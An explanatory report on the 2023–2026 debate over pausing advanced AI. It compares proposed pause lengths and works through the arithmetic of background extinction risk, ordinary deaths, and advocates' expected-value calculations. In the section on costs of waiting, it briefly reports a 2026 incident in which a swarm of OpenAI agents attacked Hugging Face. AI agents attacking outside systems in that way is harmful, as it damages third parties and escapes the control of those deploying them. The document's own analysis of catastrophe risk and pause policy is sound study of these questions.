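# Does pausing AI cost almost nothing? Background risk, lives lost and the 2023–2026 debate

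## What does it mean to say that pausing AI costs almost nothing?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a deliberate halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Calls for one have grown from an open letter in March 2023 to a bill before the US Congress in September 2026. Most supporters worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They think it could cause an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. AI catastrophe risk, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the chance that building superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

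Some advocates of a pause say or assume that waiting does little harm. They reason that little else threatens to wipe out humanity soon, so people will very probably still be around to use AI after spending thirty years making it safe. Opponents answer that people die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points to 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him anyway. Accelerationists, who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, conclude that developers should build it as fast as possible.

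Both sides can have their facts right because they are talking about different costs. All of these costs grow with the length of the pause, and the proposed lengths differ enormously.

### How long a pause?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, started the public debate by asking for a modest pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describe a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4, which would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), the institute's Anthony Aguirre gives the term as "at least six months" and says more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

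Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, declined to sign. In TIME, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He thought six months was absurdly short for the task. He wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long, which implies thirty years or more. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

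Other campaigners name a condition instead of a date. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began protesting in May 2023, calls for a treaty against more powerful general-purpose AI until developers know how to build provably safe systems and those systems are under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. Nobody knows how long these conditions would take to meet, or whether anyone could meet them.

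*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The ban would cover systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House version's threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. The bill did not pass in 2026. Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

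Two more proposals for long pauses followed that autumn. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group argued for a "hardwired pause", in which governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved ones. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Ana Maria Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

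The heads of the AI companies want something milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a proposal from July 2026. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, so his plan is not a pause as defined above. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

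The delays Amodei proposed for specific steps are far shorter than a year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and that Anthropic delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on better models during the first 14 days after training it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14-day promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading Amodei's follow-up, he revised the comparison to say that the driver slows only to 85.

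OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and keep to them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a certain milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify an initial limit or a date.

| Date | Proposal | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, open letter | At least six months |
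| March 2023 | Yudkowsky, in TIME | Indefinite; safety work might take 30 years or more |
| From May 2023 | PauseAI | Until AI is provably safe and under democratic control |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, book and treaty | Unlimited |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
| September 2026 | Amodei | A year or two gained by slowing, without a halt |
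| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Permanent for superintelligence; until rules exist for other advanced AI |
| October 2026 | "Hardwired pause", in Mint | A decade or more |
| November 2026 | Hendrycks | Indefinite, for the biggest training runs |
| November 2026 | Pachocki | Until monitoring reaches a milestone |

### Three costs of waiting

One risk of a pause is that some other global catastrophe strikes before it ends. Part of this danger is natural extinction risk, the chance that something humanity did not create, such as an asteroid or supervolcano, wipes it out. That part is tiny by most estimates. There is also anthropogenic risk, the chance of catastrophe from human activity such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and the risk from existing AI systems, which a halt to new training would not remove. Amodei takes seriously an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a swarm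 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who argues on safety grounds that a pause costs almost nothing has to show that the total of all these risks is small, not just the natural part.

Enforcing a pause could raise the total. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to stop large training runs. He later clarified that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side and was not proposing a nuclear first strike. He thought the risk was justified because he was nearly certain that superhuman AI built under present conditions would kill everyone. The article does not mention natural extinction risk.

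Background danger counts against a pause only to the extent that superintelligence would have reduced it, because the rest would exist with or without a pause. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, each year of delay prolongs people's exposure to those dangers.

Ordinary mortality means the deaths from disease, ageing, accidents and violence that occur every year without any global catastrophe. A pause adds to these deaths when someone dies of a condition that AI would have cured in time. Amodei illustrates the harm of a late cure with the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But a pause is responsible for only some of the deaths that occur each day. A death can be attributed to a pause only if, without the pause, AI would have arrived, done no catastrophic harm,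 produced a treatment, and got that treatment to the patient in time.

Hendrycks questioned how much medicine would lose from a pause. According to Constantin's report, he said that the frontier labs other than Google put few people on healthcare, and that at some of them the healthcare team is one person or nobody. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a general-purpose model can help biologists whether or not its developer employs a health team, and opponents of a pause are mostly thinking of future systems that could do the research themselves.

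A pause would also delay the other benefits AI might bring: faster economic growth, scientific discovery, less suffering, and a better quality of life for people who would have lived anyway. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. How much is lost depends heavily on what the pause covers. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. The hardwired pause would similarly use chips that deliver the economic benefits of current models but cannot practically train new ones. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill is stricter. The Standard reports that it would bar developers from even fine-tuning a system above the threshold during the pause. Yudkowsky considered an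 exception for AI trained only on biology, but said he would drop it the moment it complicated matters.

Exemptions of this kind keep much of the present benefit of AI and perhaps some of the future medical benefit. They do nothing about nuclear war or pandemics. A probability of extinction, a number of deaths and a loss of income have no common unit, so "almost nothing" can be accurate for one of them but not for another.

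### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years without the event is (1 − *h*)^*T*. If the rate of global catastrophe were 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of one would be about 0.05% over six months, 0.2% over two years and 3% over thirty years. At 1% a year, the chances would be about 0.5%, 2% and 26%. Someone could therefore consider the background risk negligible over the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause but not over Yudkowsky's thirty-year one, while assuming the same annual rate for both.

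The same arithmetic applies to a single person. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If a person's rate stayed at 0.07% for life, their average remaining lifespan would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. He puts the actual average for people alive today at about 40 years, which in a constant-rate model means a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Much of the disagreement about waiting comes from using different hazard rates. Advocates who say a pause costs almost nothing have in mind the rate for humanity as a whole, while their opponents have in mind the rate for individuals, which is high even in a century when humanity suffers no catastrophe.

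In the simple picture, humanity takes the risk of launching superintelligence once, at launch, as the heart patient does on the operating table. Bostrom, describing a 2021 model by Binder, calls the danger of the switch itself "transition" risk and the danger that builds up with every year spent in a given condition "state" risk. Waiting always adds state risk, but it lowers transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the launch safer.

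Suppose humanity launches after *T* years, when the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe is *p*. The chance of getting safely through both the wait and the launch is (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *p*). With a launch risk of 10% and no wait, that is 90%. If humanity waits ten years at the invented background rate *h* of 0.1% a year, and the launch risk drops to 5%, the chance rises to about 94%. If researchers learn nothing in that time and the launch risk is still 10%, it falls to about 89%. So even when the background risk is very low, waiting slightly lowers the chance of safety if nobody uses the time well. Amodei had this worry about the 2023 letter. He could not see what anyone would do with the extra time, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that year. He thinks the models of 2026 are a "gold mine" for such research.

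A permanent ban is an odd case for the formula. There is no launch risk because there is no launch, but the wait never ends, so with any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving it falls towards zero over the centuries.

The single launch is a simplification. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may come through many small advances and releases, though he expects the reasoning to carry over. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones instead modelled an AI that carries a constant extinction risk for every year it runs. If that is closer to the truth, AI catastrophe risk accumulates too, and would continue to do so after a safe launch.

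This arithmetic doesn't settle how to weigh deaths during a pause against the loss of humanity's future. On the person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but the loss is no greater because later generations never exist. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, so even a very long delay can be justified if it makes extinction less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In his 2026 paper, he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

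## Where does the low figure for natural extinction risk come from?

The low figure is based on how long humanity has lasted. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, so it has survived every natural danger of that period, including any that nobody has identified. Researchers can't calculate the risk from past human extinctions, because there have been none. They could add up the odds of the natural hazards they know about, but scientists discovered many of those only in the last hundred years, and there may be others still to find.

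The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he considers a natural risk of 1% per century and says there would be "a very small chance" of surviving 2,000 such centuries in a row. That chance is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million. A natural risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with humanity's survival.

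### From survival to an upper bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculate how high the natural hazard could be. They assume a constant rate *μ* per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). For rates this small, this nearly equals (1 − *h*)^*T*, the formula in the previous section.

For each possible extinction rate, they calculate the probability that humanity would have survived 200,000 years. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability is about 1 in 10⁸⁷. At 1 in 87,000 it is 10%, and at 1 in a million it is 82%.

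"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" rejects with "modest confidence" any annual extinction rate that gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the past 200,000 years, and with "near certainty" any rate that gave it less than a one-in-a-million chance. (The paper compares each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, but survival is 99.8% likely at the baseline, so this changes almost nothing.) Solving e^(−200,000*μ*) = 0.1 for the annual rate *μ* gives 2.30/200,000, or 1 in 87,000. The stricter cut-off gives 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,500, which the paper states as roughly 1 in 14,000. Both published figures are correct, given the assumptions.

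The 10% is the chance that humanity would have lasted this long if the hazard were exactly 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true hazard is higher than that. Calculating the second chance also requires a view on how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record, and the paper doesn't include one.

The calculation assumes a constant hazard, but if the hazard rose and fell, the same calculation would still limit its average over the whole period. The starting date matters more than this assumption. Fossils from Morocco may put the origin of *Homo sapiens* at 315,000 years ago, which would tighten the two bounds to about 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the 10% bound to 1 in 870,000.

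### Ord's estimate

All of these figures are upper bounds, and the true hazard could be far lower. Humanity would very probably have survived 200,000 years at a hazard of 1 in a million a year or at 1 in 100 million, so its survival tells us almost nothing about which is closer to the truth. Counting from the start of the genus Homo lowers the bound tenfold only because the record is ten times longer.

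Estimating natural extinction risk requires looking at individual hazards. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano, and 1 in a billion from an exploding star. These add up to about 1 in 10,000, and supervolcanoes account for 99% of the total.

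The asteroid figure is based on the best data. In an average century, the Earth's chance of being hit by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, is around 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids of that size with orbits near the Earth's, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Ord therefore estimates that the risk this century is at most a hundredth of the average. Comets of that size hit about as often and are harder to spot and deflect.

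The supervolcano figure is much less certain. Ord puts the chance of an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock at about 1 in 200 per century. His risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century therefore implies that about one in 50 such eruptions would end in existential catastrophe. He relies on the survival record here too, since at one eruption per 200 centuries humanity has already lived through about ten. But if the true share were one in five, humanity would still have had an 11% chance of surviving ten eruptions, and the total natural risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per century instead of 1 in 10,000.

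Ord acknowledges that his estimates are subjective. In *The Precipice*, he warns readers not to treat them as precise, since they are only meant to show "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). They also cover more than the estimates by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, because they include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a statistical shortcut to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The formula is 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of periods without the event. For 200,000 years without extinction, this gives 1 in 600,000 a year, close to Ord's figure.

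| Figure | Per year | Ten-year pause | Thirty-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, near certainty | 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Upper bound, modest confidence | 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 0.03% |
| Upper bound from the origin of *Homo*, modest confidence | 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| Estimate from the formula 1/(3*n*) | 1 in 600,000 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

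The 1 in 87,000 bound gives an upper limit of 0.011% on the risk over a ten-year pause, more than ten times Ord's estimate of 0.001%. The two figures don't conflict, because Ord's estimate, which relies partly on his judgment about volcanoes, falls below that limit. Which one an advocate of a pause cites makes little practical difference, because even the most cautious figure in the table is well under 1%.

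### Was humanity just lucky?

People can only study the history of a species that survived. In the interview with Ord, Wiblin imagined thousands of planets with humans on them. However dangerous those planets were, people on the few where humans survived would see no extinction in their past and conclude that they were safe. If humanity is in that position, its long survival makes the natural risk look lower than it is.

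Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the past is still informative. A species can study its own record only after it has developed language, writing and science, a stage they call "observerhood". Suppose that reaching this stage depends on a chance event that takes a million years on average, while natural disasters typically wipe out a species within 1,000 years. Nearly every species would die out first. The few that became observers would take only about 1,000 years on average, because species would rarely survive much longer than that. Observers in a very dangerous world would therefore usually see a short past, but humanity sees a long one. In this model, the bias can raise the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000 at most, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000.

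This reply depends on observers being able to arrive early. If developing science always takes at least 190,000 years, then every species that studies its own survival record has a past at least that long, however lucky it was to survive, and only the last 10,000 years of human survival count as evidence. The 10% cut-off would then rule out only hazards above about 1 in 4,300 a year, which is 0.23% over a ten-year pause. If science took the full 200,000 years, humanity's survival would provide no evidence about the hazard.

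The paper considers such a fixed timetable implausible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, it puts the probability of surviving for 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million. (Its formula gives about 1 in 485 million, which slightly strengthens its case.) If we allow for that much luck, we should also allow for a species lucky enough to develop science quickly. The paper accepts that humans were very unlikely to do so within their first 10,000 years, but argues that it would be overconfident to put the odds below 1 in 200 million. It also tests less rigid models, in which observers need many steps to appear or become more likely over time. Those models produced a seriously misleading record only if observers had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the first 10,000 years.

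They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable can't have been very rigid. This is weaker evidence about science, which came much later everywhere.

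Ord is less sure of the reply than the paper he co-wrote suggests. Koehler asked him whether people with a much shorter past would have had time to become intelligent enough to ask the question. He said this was where complications came in, and conceded that some theories of anthropics (the study of how to reason from one's own existence as an observer) would create problems for parts of his book.

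Other species provide a check that largely avoids this difficulty, because people can study extinct animals as easily as surviving ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk is constant over time, either figure implies a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in a million a year. *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of those relatives to extinction, so the natural rate may have been lower. The evidence from other species is a better reason to trust the low figure than the argument about lucky observers, because it doesn't depend on any theory of how observers arise.

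### Which dangers does the figure cover?

The survival argument applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since the record began. Ord thinks that people are, if anything, safer from natural hazards than their ancestors. For about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, humans lived only in Africa, where a disaster on a single continent might have killed them all. Now they live on many continents and have more kinds of crops and better technology.

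Baum accepts that asteroids and eruptions have probably not become more common just as civilisation arose. But he argues that the harm they do depends on the people they strike, and that modern civilisation is fragile in new ways. A solar storm disrupted telegraph systems in 1859. He cites estimates that storms of that size recur every 100 to 500 years. For most of human history they did practically no harm, but now they threaten power networks and satellites. The studies he reviews do not suggest that such a storm would bring down civilisation, though he notes that nobody had examined the question directly.

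Baum's point about collapse is harder to answer. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so 200,000 years without human extinction can't put a similar limit on the chance that a natural disaster destroys civilisation. If survivors never rebuilt it, that could be an existential catastrophe too. Baum doesn't calculate how large this risk is, and he calls his conclusions tentative. His critique is a reason to treat the low figure as incomplete, but it doesn't show that the full risk is high.

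Pandemics are the clearest gap in the evidence from humanity's survival record. Thousands of years ago, a lethal new disease might have killed one isolated group and left no trace, while today travellers could carry it around the world. Ord leaves pandemics out of his natural total for this reason, although he puts the existential risk from naturally arising ones at a similar 1 in 10,000 per century. The record is still a partial check on high estimates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows. Most of that risk would then be anthropogenic, but people would still face it during a pause.

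The method is almost useless for inventions. When Baum wrote in 2022, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years. His formula then gives about 1 in 230 a year, or roughly 4% over ten years. Because 77 years without extinction is too short a record to rule out a high hazard, these figures don't estimate the danger from nuclear war. Ord had to estimate the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI by other means, and he puts each well above his total for natural risks.

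## Who argued that waiting is cheap, and on what grounds?

Few people who call for a pause cite natural extinction risk, or any other background risk, to show that waiting would lose little. Most argue that AI is dangerous enough to justify the losses from a delay, and many say little about those losses. The clearest exception is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people were debating AI risk long before 2023.

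### The clearest statement

Vladimir Nesov wrote the comment in reply to *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post that argues against ever accepting a risk of human extinction. According to the post, people who accept such a risk once will keep finding reasons to accept it again, until extinction is nearly certain. It compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. (With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about 1 in 83 million.) The post makes exceptions if AI might lower the total risk of extinction, for example by helping to prevent nuclear war, or if the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny.

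Nesov pictures an urn in which some of the draws mean extinction. He sees building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, as different from other draws because, if it goes well, the world becomes robustly safe and nobody has to draw again. A company might therefore have reason to carry on even if it believed the risk of extinction was 10%. Whether it does depends on the alternative, which for a single company is likely to be that a competitor builds AGI instead.

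For humanity as a whole, the alternative is a global pause. Nesov calls the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AGI "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". The closest such threat he can imagine is advanced biotechnology of a kind not yet on the horizon. He guesses that it would take at least many decades to develop without AI, and that even then it wouldn't bring immediate doom, since large nuclear arsenals have existed for decades without a global nuclear war. He concludes that it makes sense to work towards a pause of many decades or more.

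This is a much broader claim than the one about asteroids and volcanoes. Humanity's 200,000-year record can't support it, because the danger Nesov has in mind is a future invention. He is relying on his own judgment about biotechnology.

The claim also covers only literal extinction. Nesov accepts that other global catastrophes have a "moderate probability" over several decades, and that some could disrupt civilisation for millennia. He makes the pause conditional on a vigorous effort to work out alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He doesn't mention the people who would die of ordinary causes during the pause.

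### What campaigners say about the cost

Otto Barten, director of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, and Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI, came close to Nesov's argument in a 2023 op-ed. They asked governments to ban the training of models likely to be more capable than GPT-4. They wrote that, according to Ord's *The Precipice*, AI is more likely to cause extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined.

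Their ranking is correct. Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and far less for natural hazards, so the risks on their list total about 3.6%. The list omits several other dangers, mostly unforeseen or miscellaneous human-made ones, which Ord puts at a further 5.4%. His non-AI total is therefore about 9%, still slightly below his figure for AI.

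But even if AI is the largest single danger, waiting isn't necessarily safe. Barten and Meindertsma describe the extinction risk from most other global problems as relatively small, but they don't conclude that a delay would do little harm. They argue for a pause mainly because people usually solve hard problems by trial and error, and the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no second chance.

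They could have made the stronger argument, because they quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who said he had met nobody at the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" by training a next-generation model below 1%. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in a million a year, humanity would take about 10,000 years to accumulate a 1% risk.

PauseAI bases its argument only on the size of the AI risk. In its FAQ, it cites an average estimate of 30% among AI safety researchers for the chance of a very bad outcome, with answers ranging from 2% to 97%. For AI researchers in general, the average is 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI asks whether readers would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. That figure is higher than the typical researcher's estimate, since half answered 5% or less, although few people would board at 5% either.

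In the plane analogy, people who refuse to board are assumed to be safe. Bostrom's heart patient also faces a risky choice, but he will die if he refuses the operation. PauseAI's FAQ doesn't discuss what other catastrophes or disease might do to people on the ground.

The Future of Life Institute had less to justify, since it asked for a pause of only six months in its open letter. It promised a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems. At Ord's rate, the natural risk over six months is about 1 in 2 million, but the Institute didn't make that point in the letter.

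Yudkowsky is nearly certain that AI will cause extinction if developers go ahead now, a premise he and Soares put in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His case for waiting therefore depends even less than the others' on a low background risk. If thirty years of research lowered the risk of a launch only from 95% to 90%, the chance of a safe launch would still double, from 5% to 10%. Waiting would be the better choice unless the chance of some other catastrophe during those thirty years was above 50%, or about 2.3% a year.

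Advocates who expect extinction without a pause can admit that pausing would do serious harm. One sympathetic reader of Yudkowsky's TIME article wrote that his measures would sacrifice valuable technology and risk deadly confrontations, but thought even this much harm was justified if the alternative was extinction.

Others say that the harm from waiting is small only compared with what is at stake. In 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, held a debate on pausing AI. One participant, who shared most of Yudkowsky's views, wrote that acting too late "destroys all of the value in the future" and asked whether acting too early would do any comparable harm.

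Nate Sharpe, a retired mechanical engineer, argued on the same forum against building AGI until people are far more confident that it is safe. Some people say humanity needs AGI to cure cancer or deal with climate change, but he replied that narrower AI might do much of that work. He also argued that AGI could put everything at risk. The executive director of PauseAI US wanted to go further and stop immediately, adding that "we can worry about benefits after", which leaves open how much a pause would sacrifice.

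A PauseAI activist on the forum said that about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new GPT model. The activist guessed that GPT-5 would carry roughly that risk, and so would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. The activist accepted some risk because AI might reduce other existential risks and cure ageing. The activist would have accepted more if there had been a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics and other human-made dangers, but thought AI progress would probably increase those dangers before reducing them.

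On Ord's figures, a risk of 1 in 10,000 equals a century of natural risk but only about six weeks of total non-AI risk, which is 9% per century. Whether an advocate finds the risk of each new model large or small may therefore depend on whether they are thinking only of natural hazards or also of engineered pandemics.

Another participant called the activist's threshold of 1 in 10,000 "wild", because that chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths. The same discussion included a claim that Ord's figures are many orders of magnitude too high and that the risk of extinction through nuclear war is about 6 in a trillion per year. On that estimate, a century of waiting would add practically no extinction risk from war. A third participant would accept a pause if AI risk were above one in three, more than 3,000 times the activist's threshold, but said the decision should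 depend on how much a pause would improve matters, not on how high the risk is.

### A calculation for waiting until 2100

A PauseAI supporter on LessWrong tried to calculate that improvement in response to people who say that pause advocates ignore the benefits of AI. The supporter used expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

The calculation sets the value of a future at zero if AI never surpasses human intelligence and at least a trillion more people live worthwhile lives. If superintelligence goes wrong, those lives are lost, at $1 million each, for a total of $10¹⁸. If superintelligence arrives by 2034 and goes right, it is worth the combined annual output of a trillion present-day Earths, or about $10²⁶. Waiting until 2100 reduces this value by $10²⁴, or 1%, to account for the billions of people who would die and the suffering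 that would continue during the extra 66 years.

| | Superintelligence by 2034 | Superintelligence in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes right | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes right | $10²⁶ | $0.99 × 10²⁶ |
| Value if it goes wrong | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | $5.0 × 10²⁵ | $6.9 × 10²⁵ |

Waiting comes out about 39% better. The supporter chose 50% as the chance of success by 2034 to be generous to optimists, and thinks the real chance is well below that. The increase of 20 percentage points is also an assumption, based on the hope that researchers would use the time to learn how to align AI. But because the delay itself reduces expected value by only 1%, waiting would still be better if 66 years of research raised the chance of success from 50% to just 51%.

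The argument therefore depends heavily on the 1% allowance for delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 4 billion people would die in 66 years. At the supporter's own figure of $1 million per life, that comes to $4 × 10¹⁵, far less than the $10²⁴ set aside for the delay. The allowance is small as a percentage only because the value of success includes an enormous future, most of which would belong to people who don't exist yet.

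The calculation doesn't include any catastrophe other than AI. It assumes that humanity is certain to reach 2100 with its prospects intact, and its zero point assumes that a trillion more people will live even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. A commenter objected that this ignores the possibility that civilisation could collapse permanently for lack of greater intelligence. The supporter replied that the world would most likely keep improving until 2100. The supporter also invited readers to add the probability of another disaster, but doubted that this would change the conclusion.

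The supporter is right about the numbers in the table. Waiting has the higher expected value unless the chance of losing humanity's future to something other than AI before 2100 is more than about 28%, or 0.5% a year. Ord's non-AI total implies only about 6% over 66 years. That would lower the expected value of waiting to about $6.5 × 10²⁵, still well above the $5.0 × 10²⁵ for not waiting.

But the supporter also claimed that the calculation should persuade anyone who puts AI catastrophe risk at 5% or more. At 5%, the chance of success is already 95%, so there is no room to add 20 points. Even if waiting removed the AI risk completely, it would preserve at most 99% of the value of an early success, compared with an expected 95% from launching in 2034. Subtract a 6% chance of another catastrophe, and waiting falls to about 93%. It now loses, although the pause has made AI perfectly safe. (This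 assumes that a successful superintelligence in 2034 would have prevented the other catastrophes.)

The commenter also questioned whether a future run by AI with alien goals would be worthless. If such a future had substantial value, a failed launch would be a smaller loss and waiting would gain less. The supporter thought this was the main source of their disagreement, and accepted that someone who considers such a future good could use the same formula to argue for rushing.

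A commenter on Nicholas Decker's blog made a similar calculation but stated the missing condition. In the commenter's example, building AGI now gives humanity a 30% chance of a future lasting 10 billion years plus the 300 years gained by not waiting, while playing it safe gives a 90% chance of 10 billion years. The expected values are about 3 billion and 9 billion years. The commenter said the answer could be different for anyone who thinks humanity is more likely to die out from causes AGI could have prevented than from AGI itself. The example doesn't divide the cautious path's 10% chance of failure between AI and other causes.

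### The argument step by step

None of these advocates sets out every step. To conclude that a long pause costs almost nothing, they would need something like the following premises:

1. If developers build superintelligence soon, there is a substantial chance of an existential catastrophe.
2. People will use a pause to lower that chance considerably.
3. Other catastrophes are unlikely to destroy humanity's future during the pause, and the pause itself will not make them much likelier.
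4. Humanity will still be able to build superintelligence afterwards, and will choose to do so once it is safe.
5. The deaths and other losses during the pause are small compared with the value of a good future.

Let *p*₀ be the AI catastrophe risk of launching now and *p*₁ the risk after the pause. Let *B* be the chance that the pause exposes humanity to a catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented, and let *d* be the share of a good future's value that the delay uses up. If a catastrophe of either kind counts as zero, waiting is better when

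(1 − *B*) × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀.

The formula assumes premise 4. Someone who expects a pause to become permanent would have to multiply the left-hand side by the probability that the pause ends.

| Text | AI risk now (*p*₀) | AI risk after waiting (*p*₁) | Other catastrophes (*B*) | Loss from delay (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's comment | 10% or more, as an example | No figure | "Vanishingly small", for extinction only | Not discussed |
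| Barten and Meindertsma | Larger than other risks combined | Low enough to convince regulators | Relatively small for most threats | Not discussed |
| PauseAI, FAQ | 14% or 30% on average | Close to zero ("provably safe") | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Calculation for 2100 | 50% | 30% | Zero | 1% |
| Comment on Decker's blog | 70% | 10%, together with *B* | Included in the 10% | 300 years in 10 billion |

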